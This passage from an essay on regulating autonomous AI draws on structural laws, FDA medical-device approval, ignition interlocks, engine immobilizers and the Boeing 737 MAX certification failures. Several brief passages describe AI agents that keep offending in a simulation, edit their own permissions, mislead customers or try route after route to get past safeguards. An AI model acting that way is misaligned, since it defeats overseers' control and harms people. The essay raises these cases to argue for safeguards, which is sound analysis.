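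A design rule is the easiest to check, but it is also the most likely to require the wrong thing because the regulator has to know the solution. Under a performance rule, the regulator only has to know how to measure success, which is easy for speed and hard for good judgment. Regulators tend to use risk-management rules when they know neither. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same four stages in British rules on online content and finance, in data protection law and in the EU's AI Act: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures, and correct what failed. This approach is flexible, but inspectors mostly see evidence about the firm and learn about the machine only indirectly.

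### Steel mailboxes and slow robots

Some advance rules limit what a machine can do, however it makes its decisions. Estonia, for example, caps the speed of delivery robots at six kilometres per hour. Others keep a machine out of certain areas, let a person stop it, or require a person to approve an action before it happens.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng distinguishes such limits from threats in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006). He calls a prohibition backed by punishment "fiat", whereas a structural law changes the arrangements that make the conduct possible or worthwhile. Cheng imagines a post office that collects mail in open wicker baskets, so that nosy neighbors read each other's letters. The legislature could raise the penalty for stealing mail and station a few police officers beside baskets, or it could require steel boxes with hinged openings. Americans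 have roughly this kind of box, and hardly anybody tries to break into them.

Cheng distinguishes structural laws that help the police catch offenders (Type I) from those that make the offense difficult to commit at all (Type II). A surveillance camera beside a mailbox is Type I because it still relies on the thief's fear of punishment. Making the mailbox out of steel is Type II, since it works equally well whether or not the thief fears prison.

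Hard limits suit machines because they work regardless of how the software behaves. A robot whose motor can't exceed six kilometres per hour stays slow even if its software misreads a signal or has a fault nobody anticipated. Similarly, a company that gives an AI agent no access to its bank account can be confident that the agent won't empty it, even without knowing what the agent is trying to do or whether it would respond to a fine.

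How reliable a mandatory safeguard is depends on where it is enforced. If a robot's main program also enforces its speed cap, one bug could both make the robot move too fast and disable the cap, so a separate device that cuts the power is safer. Similarly, permissions are not a hard limit on a software agent that can edit them.

Required human approval is a weaker limit than the others because it works only if the person pays attention. Reed and colleagues warn that people may rubber-stamp whatever an AI system suggests. A high volume of decisions makes this problem worse. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 100,000 road crossings Starship's robots make in a day, the company would need more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts to approve them. If the robots requested approval only when they were uncertain, say at one crossing in a hundred, one or two people would be enough, but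 the safeguard would then depend on the robots detecting their own uncertainty.

Structural laws still need some fiat behind them. A company might leave out the speed limiter to save money, so the state has to threaten it with a penalty. This threat is much easier to enforce because an inspector can check one decision by the company instead of thousands of decisions by its robots. Cheng counts this as a chief advantage of structural laws, since institutions are few, easy to find and usually have good economic reasons to comply. He notes that compliance with American income tax is high for wages, where employers withhold the tax, but much lower for income that nobody withholds or reports.

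Cheng also cites research in which a 50% chance of punishment had some deterrent effect while a 10% chance had almost none. If people respond this way, a very large fine can't make up for rare enforcement, even when it keeps the expected penalty the same. That strengthens the case for steel boxes wherever police can't watch most of the baskets.

A physical barrier like the steel box is not always available. Cheng's example is a duty to shovel snow from the sidewalk, where the state has to deal with each homeowner because there is no central institution to regulate. People who download an AI model and run it at home pose a similar problem, because they may be able to remove the developer's built-in limits. Cheng accepts that determined thieves can cut through steel, but argues that police can concentrate on the few who try once the boxes have stopped everyone else. He is less sure about the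 effect on social norms, since people who rely on a barrier may stop policing themselves.

### When nobody can write down what the system should do

Type certification assumes that the company can describe its product and the regulator can test the description. Both are harder when the product is a program that learns from examples. Engineers can specify that a robot must stop for pedestrians, but they use a learning system because they can't write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian.

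So the regulator has to rely heavily on tests, and detecting rare failures takes many of them. If a robot fails with probability *p* at each crossing, independently of the others, the probability that it completes *n* crossings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million crossings, testers need about 3 million crossings without a single failure. Starship's fleet makes that many in a month. Ten test robots making 200 crossings a day each would take about four years, and testers might have to start again with a new version of the software.

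Engineers can find a rare failure with far fewer tests if they already suspect its cause. Suppose that darkness, a bright advertisement and an oddly placed signal coincide at one crossing in 10,000, and that the robot fails 1% of the time when they do. That is one failure per million crossings overall. A tester who stages this combination 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but has to think of the combination first.

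AI agents are even harder to certify because the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to pursue it. Tests of the methods it has already used may not cover what it does next. Reed and colleagues also describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behavior shifts as its interactions accumulate. The product can then diverge from the approved version even if nobody updates it.

### How the FDA approves medical AI

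The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for years regulated medical devices that use AI, such as software that marks possible tumors on a scan. By the end of 2025, it had issued 1,430 authorizations for these devices, including 331 that year, according to Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*.

A device can reach the market by three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials. New kinds of device with lower risk can use the De Novo route. The third route, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute, requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and Youn found that 96.2% of the AI authorizations came through 510(k). This route is popular because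 it doesn't require a maker to test the device on patients in a new study.

A device maker can ask the FDA to authorize future updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. Other regulators could copy this approach.

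In a January 2025 webinar, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves alone) don't fall below a set level. If retraining makes the software 20% faster with no loss of accuracy, the maker can release the new version and document the change. But if the maker also wants doctors to use a different dose of the imaging drug, which isn't in the plan, it needs a new review.

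The plan is a performance rule for future versions of the product. It works because the maker knows roughly what it wants to improve and can measure whether it succeeded. The FDA advises makers to include only a few specific changes that they can verify, so a plan to let the software learn whatever seems useful would presumably fail. A competitor that later seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with the device must use the version from before any changes made under the plan, which prevents standards from gradually slipping.

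### What the recalls show

It is harder to establish whether this system catches faulty devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance, which is about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

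This may be good evidence that the FDA should require more testing. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department couldn't confirm the numbers. A bigger problem is that recalls are a poor measure of danger, because a company that monitors its product carefully may recall it for a fault that a careless company would never notice. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies might also have more recalls because they sell more units and get more complaints.

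*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, makes the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls look weaker. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware, their model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the FDA would have to require about 80 more studies to prevent one recall in a year.

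Whether a device included hardware made more difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were purely software, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. Devices with reports of problems in use also seemed more likely to be recalled. Such problems can arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions its developers didn't expect, and a test on stored scans would miss many of them.

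Lee and colleagues propose that some clearances should expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. This seems better suited to the evidence than requiring a large trial of every device. Hospitals could start using a device, but its maker would have to find out how it performs there to keep the clearance.

### Do regulators know enough?

In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, who favors punitive damages for near misses, argues that advance rules for AI require agreement about how large the risks are and which precautions are worth their cost. Experts disagree wildly about both, so legislators may pass rules that are useless or far too strict. Liability doesn't need this agreement because it relies on the firm's own knowledge.

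Certification partly makes up for the regulator's lack of knowledge by requiring the applicant to supply it. For the self-landing aircraft in the earlier example, the FAA only had to judge whether the company's evidence was good enough. That takes less expertise than inventing the aircraft or its tests, though still a lot. The applicant also gets no permission until it produces the evidence, so gaps in the evidence cost it money, whereas in a lawsuit they often hurt the victim.

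A regulator still has to decide how much safety is worth paying for. *The Volcker Rule as Structural Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) argues that nobody can reliably quantify in advance the effects of a rule like the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, and that courts are wrong to demand it. That may be true, but the same uncertainty makes a bad rule of this kind hard to recognize. When the benefits are this uncertain, cheap precautions such as stop buttons and incident logs are easier to defend than expensive ones.

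Weil also objects that firms have little reason to do more than a rule requires, or to keep improving a system after approval. This is correct, and it is the best reason to keep liability alongside the rule. Approval that expires would give firms more reason to keep improving their systems.

### Delay, capture and old rules

The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take between five and nine years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

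Delaying a product for safety review can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose makers develop ten medical devices. Nine would each save 20 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 50 people before anyone recalled it. A review that always catches the bad device prevents those 50 deaths, but if it takes a year, 180 people die whom the other nine devices would have saved. If it takes three months, 45 people die because of the delay, so the review saves five lives overall. A long review makes more sense for airliners, because a bad design can kill hundreds of people at once and passengers can fly in older aircraft during the review.

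The FDA authorized 331 AI products in 2025, so a regulator can handle a large number of them, but the FDA mainly used a route that demands less evidence. A regulator can reduce this conflict between volume and thoroughness by reviewing dangerous uses closely and harmless ones hardly at all. It can also let a product start with a few users under close observation.

Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A certification guide that the FAA shares with industry describes a transition to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in an applicant's compliance work. That could be a sensible way to save experts' time for the applicants that need them, or it could be the beginning of capture, and an outsider would have trouble telling which. Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft is the famous case. Publishing test results and paying for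 independent tests would make the difference easier to see. Lawsuits provide another check, because the regulator doesn't choose the jury, unless the legislature gives approved products a compliance defence. Capture isn't only a problem for advance rules, since companies can also lobby for protection from liability, as American suppliers of implant materials successfully did in the 1990s.

Rules also go out of date, and design rules usually do so fastest because a new technology may not need the feature they require. Performance rules last longer, but only while the test still measures something important. The FDA faces this problem now with generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA therefore has a chance to write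 rules before the products arrive.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper that would set requirements for medical devices according to how serious a mistake could be and how independently the device acts, as the law firm Katten (2026) explains. The paper also suggests assessing a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess a doctor's, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. This approach accepts that nobody can check every answer beforehand, just as nobody can for a new doctor. Unlike a new doctor, however, a device can repeat the same mistake in many hospitals at once.

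The paper isn't guidance and isn't binding. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. One topic is how to handle foundation models, which are general-purpose models that device makers build on and often get from other companies. A model's developer could file technical details with the FDA, but this wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This division of work is reasonable until the developer changes the model, because the device maker's plan can cover only the changes it knows about.

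## Do built-in safeguards work better than threats against people?

Cheng's steel mailbox illustrates how a barrier can work better than a threat, but it provides no data. The best data come from two devices in ordinary cars. An alcohol ignition interlock stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, and an engine immobilizer stops it from starting without the right key. Neither involves AI, but both are relevant because threats deter drunk drivers and car thieves poorly, and software that threats cannot deter at all is an extreme case of the same problem.

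### What threats achieve

Threats do deter people, but severity matters less than legislators tend to assume. In *Deterrence*, an update of his 2013 research review, the criminologist Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, punishments become much harsher at 18, when adult courts take over, but a careful study of individual records found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's three-strikes law, which threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offense, reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but the prison terms probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

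The evidence on policing is stronger. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud rose much less. In a randomized experiment, doubling police patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt, and much less by catching people afterwards. A sentinel works partly like a built-in safeguard, since an officer outside a shop removes the opportunity to rob it for as long as the officer stands there.

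Nagin adds that the certainty of being caught deters people only if getting caught leads to something they dislike. A complete log therefore won't by itself restrain software like the agent that kept offending in the simulated town.

### Locking the ignition

More than half of Americans who lose their license for drunk driving keep driving anyway, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalog of evaluated crime programs. With an ignition interlock, the driver has to blow into a sensor before the engine will start. The usual limit is 0.02% blood alcohol, a quarter of the legal limit in most states. The driver also has to give more breath samples during the trip, so a sober friend can't just start the car for a drunk driver, and someone inspects the device for tampering every month or two.

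*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. In the only randomized trial, re-arrests for drunk driving were 64% lower in the group assigned to an interlock program, even though about a third of that group never had an interlock installed. Once the interlock period ended, the two groups had similar re-arrest rates. Nine other studies found a similar pattern, with a median re-arrest rate 75% lower while the interlock was in the car and 7% lower after its removal. An earlier review, *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism* (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004), also found no evidence of a lasting effect. Interlocks apparently restricted drivers while installed but did little to change their habits.

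Except in the randomized trial, drivers who got an interlock may already have been more careful people. Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov (2024), in *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices*, addressed this problem using a change in California law. Until the end of 2018, four counties required an interlock after every drunk-driving conviction. A statewide law then made it compulsory only for repeat offenders and people who had injured someone. The share of arrests that led to an interlock fell from 30.5% to 14.7% in the four counties and rose from 6.0% to 15.3% in the other 54. The researchers compared how re-arrests changed in the two groups, using difference-in-differences, as Galasso and Luo did for medical implants.

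Hedin and colleagues estimate that installing an interlock reduced the chance of another drunk-driving arrest within two years by 16.9%, and the chance of a crash by 25.9%. In the raw figures, people with interlocks had less than a quarter of the re-arrest rate of people without them, so most of that gap probably reflects who installed one. (The two years can include months before installation and after removal, so 16.9% presumably understates what the device does while it is in the car.)

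Because only about 15% of arrests led to an interlock, the devices reduced re-arrests across the state by only 2.5%. Some drivers escape conviction, some say they have no car, and others prefer a suspended license, perhaps because they intend to drive anyway. Elder and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of eligible offenders generally enter interlock programs, but about two-thirds chose the device when the alternative was electronically monitored home arrest. So installing the safeguard depended heavily on a threat against the driver.

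A safeguard can also lead people to do more of a dangerous activity. In an earlier California study that Elder and colleagues reviewed, drivers in the interlock program were 84% more likely to crash than a comparison group, probably because they could drive legally and so drove more. The interlock drivers' crash rate was about the same as that of ordinary California drivers. The newer California study found fewer crashes, so an increase isn't inevitable. But a regulator that allows more robots onto the streets because they have a good safeguard should expect some of the same effect.

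### How many deaths do interlock laws prevent?

Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) used difference-in-differences to compare alcohol-related crash deaths from 1999 to 2013 in 18 states that adopted interlock requirements for everyone convicted of drunk driving and 32 states that hadn't done so by 2013. CrimeSolutions reports that, after adjustment, states with these laws had 4.7 such deaths per 100,000 people a year, 15% lower than the 5.5 in the other states.

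If interlocks caused the fall in deaths, alcohol-related deaths should have fallen more than other crash deaths. But Kaufman and Wiebe found no statistically significant difference between the two in the ten states with the best alcohol-test data, though ten states may be too few to detect one.

Later estimates vary widely. McGinty and colleagues (2017), in *Ignition Interlock Laws*, link all-offender laws to a 7% fall in the rate of fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit, or about 1,250 crashes prevented. Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, find 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes under all-offender laws than with no law, and 9% fewer under laws that cover only repeat offenders. To account for changes in traffic, speed limits and car safety, they compared drunk drivers with drivers in fatal crashes where nobody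 was drunk, in the same state and the same three months. But they had no consistent measure of police enforcement, and a state that passes a strict interlock law may also be putting more officers on the road.

Locked engines alone can't easily explain the larger estimates. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35% to 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier drunk-driving offense. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that about 20% of offenders had an interlock installed in 2013. If the device prevents 64% of drunk driving by those who have it, the expected fall in deaths is roughly 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.64, or 5%. Even this is an overestimate, because many of the earlier offenses happened years ago and any interlock would have been removed since.

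Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws may also work through general deterrence. Drivers with no conviction may drink less before driving because they don't want to pay for an interlock. This is plausible, but it would mean that part of the best-known evidence for a safeguard reflects the effect of a threat. Alternatively, the strict states may have done something else that saved lives. Either way, the 15% and 26% figures are a poor guide to what the device itself achieves, and the randomized trial is a better one.

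### Cars that thieves couldn't start

The evidence on immobilizers is cleaner because thieves could not choose whether a car had one. The device blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key isn't in the ignition, which prevents hot-wiring. The EU required it in all new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They compared cars of the same model built before and after the device became standard, and adjusted for the car's age, the year it was built and the calendar year. What makes this a good natural experiment is that a car got the device because of when it was built, and not because its owner was worried about theft.

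They also looked for displacement, in which blocking one kind of crime pushes offenders toward another. A thief who can't hot-wire a new car might steal an older car, find a different way to start the new one, or take a motorcycle. If displacement is complete, a safeguard protects the people who have it but makes society as a whole no safer.

Suppose thieves took 50 of every 10,000 cars a year before the change, which is roughly the Dutch rate in 1995. The working paper's estimates imply about 32 thefts per 10,000 cars with the device, and about 65 per 10,000 similar cars without it, because some thieves switched to older cars. Comparing 32 with 65 makes the device look as if it halved theft, but the fall from the original 50 was about 37%. The estimate for older cars is imprecise, and this kind of displacement fades as owners scrap them. (The working paper reports larger percentages because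 it treats changes in logarithms as percentages. A coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 1 − e^−0.72, or 51%, not 72%.)

The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2015), estimates the reduction at 40% after accounting for displacement. Preventing one theft took 34 devices at €50 each, or €1,700. The working paper cites an estimate of about €6,600 for the social cost of a vehicle theft, so the mandate cost far less than the thefts it prevented, even though most of the cars would never have been stolen. Motorcycle thefts had been falling since at least 1995, and van Ours and Vollaard found no sign of displacement to them, but they didn't study other crimes in any detail.

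The effect was much weaker against more skilled thieves. Theft fell by about half for the two cheapest classes of car, which attract joyriders and people who need a ride home. The estimated fall for executive cars was about 15%, which could easily be due to chance. Professionals could steal the key from the owner's house or haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start it without the original key.

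### From drivers to software

Like Cheng's mailbox, both devices work regardless of motive, and the same is true of barriers in software. Drunk driving returned after removal, so a company likewise shouldn't assume that a program that has behaved well behind a barrier will behave well without it. A mandate therefore has to ensure that the barrier survives every software update.

The immobilizer rule also got devices installed far more reliably than California's interlock rules did. It applied to carmakers and reached every new car within a few years, whereas the interlock rules applied to individual offenders, and most arrests led to no installation. A robot fleet under one company's control is like the immobilizer case, while a downloadable AI model, whose users may be able to remove its limits, is closer to the interlock case.

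Automated systems differ from both cases because the company that builds an AI agent often builds its safeguards too, whereas a drunk driver doesn't design the breath sensor. The same engineers may overlook a danger when they build the agent and again when they set its limits. The company also has a commercial reason to set those limits loosely, since every unnecessary stop delays a delivery. Regulators could require a safeguard from a separate supplier or have an outsider inspect it regularly, as interlock programs do. That would cost more, and the supplier would still need enough access to the system to know what to block.

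A safeguard also has to be able to detect the danger. Elder and colleagues describe an early device that tested drivers' reactions to judge whether they were drunk. Sober people's reactions varied so much that the device produced too many false alarms, and later devices measured alcohol directly. An AI agent's attempt to open a bank account it has no permission to use is as easy to detect as alcohol. Detecting whether an agent is misleading a customer is more like judging drunkenness from reactions, so a safeguard against that would either miss many cases or block a lot of honest conversation.

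The biggest reason for caution is displacement, in which an offender blocked from using one method switches to another. Many car thieves gave up because learning another method took time, skill and risk. A delivery robot that misreads a light doesn't look for a way around its safeguard, so it should be easier to stop than a joyrider. But a capable AI agent pursuing a goal may try one route after another with little time or effort, and the AI agent incidents of 2026 are better evidence of that than the behavior of car thieves. If each route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open, independently of the others, a thief who tries one will almost certainly fail, while an agent that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through. The ten years that the immobilizer held out against professional thieves are therefore probably a poor guide to how long safeguards on software will last.

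Blocked attempts can serve as a warning. The review of interlock technology reports that drivers whom the device often stops from starting the car are more likely to reoffend after it is removed. A company could get a similar warning about an AI agent from a log of the actions a safeguard blocked, as long as somebody reads the log before giving the agent more access.

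## What does the record of aircraft certification show?

Every jet airliner flown by Western airlines has had to pass certification, and computers have taken over more and more of the flying. Fatal accidents on commercial jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than 5 by 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or about 0.18 per million.

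Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into four generations by their cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
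| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because they cover the same years. Fly-by-wire controls are a built-in safeguard, since the software can stop a pilot from putting the aircraft into a dangerous position. Loss-of-control accidents are 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus also left out that year's crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators hadn't established the cause.

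### Why certification gets only part of the credit

Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from certification, because there is no comparable fleet of uncertified airliners. First-generation jets were also certified, and their accident rate was about 60 times that of the newest generation. If certification helped, it probably did so because regulators kept raising the requirements as they learned from crashes.

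Much else changed over the same period. Airlines began training crews in communication and teamwork, which became standard in the 1980s. Accident investigation improved, and pilots gained confidential ways to report mistakes. Werfelman also credits industry campaigns against particular kinds of accident, such as flying a working aircraft into a hillside. An airline whose plane crashes loses customers and faces lawsuits, so liability and commercial pressure presumably helped too.

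Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016 to 2025 than in the previous decade. Still, 1,115 people died aboard commercial jets in those ten years, nearly a third of them (346) in two crashes of a newly certified model, the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How one sensor came to control the tail

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and this made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed the aircraft's nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on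 only one.

Much of what the public knows about the 737 MAX's development comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the main facts about MCAS come from Boeing's own documents.

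In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015, an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

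In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Boeing needed this change to meet the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft behaves close to a stall, so an advance rule was part of the reason that MCAS became more powerful. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. (The House investigators couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)

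The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a certificate that dated from 1967. It also exempted the aircraft from a requirement for a modern alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize multiple warnings. Boeing had argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA had delegated many of its checks to Boeing. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees can judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the agency's rules. This saves the FAA from hiring its own engineers who know the aircraft equally well. But these employees still worked for Boeing, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 company survey reported "undue pressure".

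The House committee documented four instances in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. One representative agreed with the plan to play down MCAS. Four knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another raised concerns in 2016, but only inside Boeing, about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, which later contributed to both crashes. A representative also knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a faulty alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed.

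Not all of this broke the rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the simulator result, which is a serious gap in a system that depends on the applicant's evidence.

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance entries didn't mention this remedy. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots hadn't known the software existed, Fortune (2024) reports.

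The FAA issued an emergency directive but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. These pilots knew about MCAS but couldn't regain control.

The pilots had the strongest possible reason to avoid a crash, so no legal threat could have made them try harder. Boeing resembled the fully liable firm in the earlier example because it had plenty of money and victims' families could easily identify it. Yet the prospect of lawsuits didn't lead it to connect MCAS to the second sensor already on the aircraft.

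One likely reason is that liability affects a company only through what its managers know and care about. The chief project engineer approved the MCAS redesign without fully understanding it, and the employees who had asked the right questions couldn't make the decision. Boeing also gave that engineer restricted stock options for keeping the project on schedule. Rewards for speed came immediately, while any damages would be paid years later, probably from other people's budgets.

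### The criminal case

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what Boeing had hidden from the FAA, not the deaths themselves. According to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021), prosecutors alleged that Boeing had failed to give essential details of MCAS to the FAA group that evaluated it, and had left them out of manuals and training materials. The sanction came after the harm but supported an advance rule, since certification can't work if applicants mislead the regulator.

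Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. According to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*, only $243.6 million of the $2.5 billion settlement was a criminal penalty. Another $500 million was for the victims' families, and $1.77 billion, about seven times the penalty, compensated airlines that couldn't use their aircraft while the MAX was grounded.

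Prosecutors didn't require an independent monitor because they thought the misconduct was limited to specific individuals, according to PubKGroup. They charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the 737's former chief technical pilot. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022, after defense lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat. A company can satisfy prosecutors by blaming a few employees, and a jury may then acquit them.

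In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. That May, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge didn't approve the deal. In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid and invested more than $1.1 billion, including an extra $445 million for families (Fortune, 2025). The department argued that a trial might end with no further punishment for Boeing (Fortune, 2025). The judge dismissed the charge that November.

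Some of the families challenged both agreements. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (March 2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. It also held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complains that the same court had rejected an earlier challenge as premature. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

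### The civil cases

Boeing settled the vast majority of the families' claims on undisclosed terms. Chicago juries decided two of the remaining claims in 2026, awarding $49.5 million to one family in May and $29 million to Naoise Connolly Ryan in August, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Ryan had also challenged the end of the criminal case, and her lawyer said she wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable.

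If Boeing had paid $29 million for each of the 346 victims, the total would have been about $10 billion, roughly 40 times the 2021 criminal penalty. Boeing may have paid much less, because families who settle often accept less than a jury might award. Secret settlements make it hard for other manufacturers to learn what a similar mistake would cost.

Shareholders have also sued over Boeing's alleged concealment of safety problems. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that in July 2026 an appeals court overturned a ruling that had let them sue as a group. The decision may weaken another source of pressure on managers.

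### What changed the aircraft, and what changed Boeing

| Response | Date | Time after second crash | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding by the FAA | March 2019 | 3 days | US flights stopped |
| Return to service | November 2020 | 20 months | Redesigned MCAS |
| Certification reform act | December 2020 | 21 months | Stricter rules on disclosure and delegation |
| First criminal settlement | January 2021 | 22 months | Penalty and compliance duties |
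| Second criminal settlement | May 2025 | 6 years | More money and new compliance duties |
| The two 2026 jury awards | May and August 2026 | 7 years | Damages for two families |

China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and Boeing couldn't return it to service until regulators accepted its changes. Boeing made MCAS less powerful and had it use both sensors, according to Fortune (2024). The long review also uncovered other safety problems. Regulators could ground the aircraft without proving that anyone was at fault, but they did so only after two crashes. Grounding it after the first would have saved the 157 people who died in the second.

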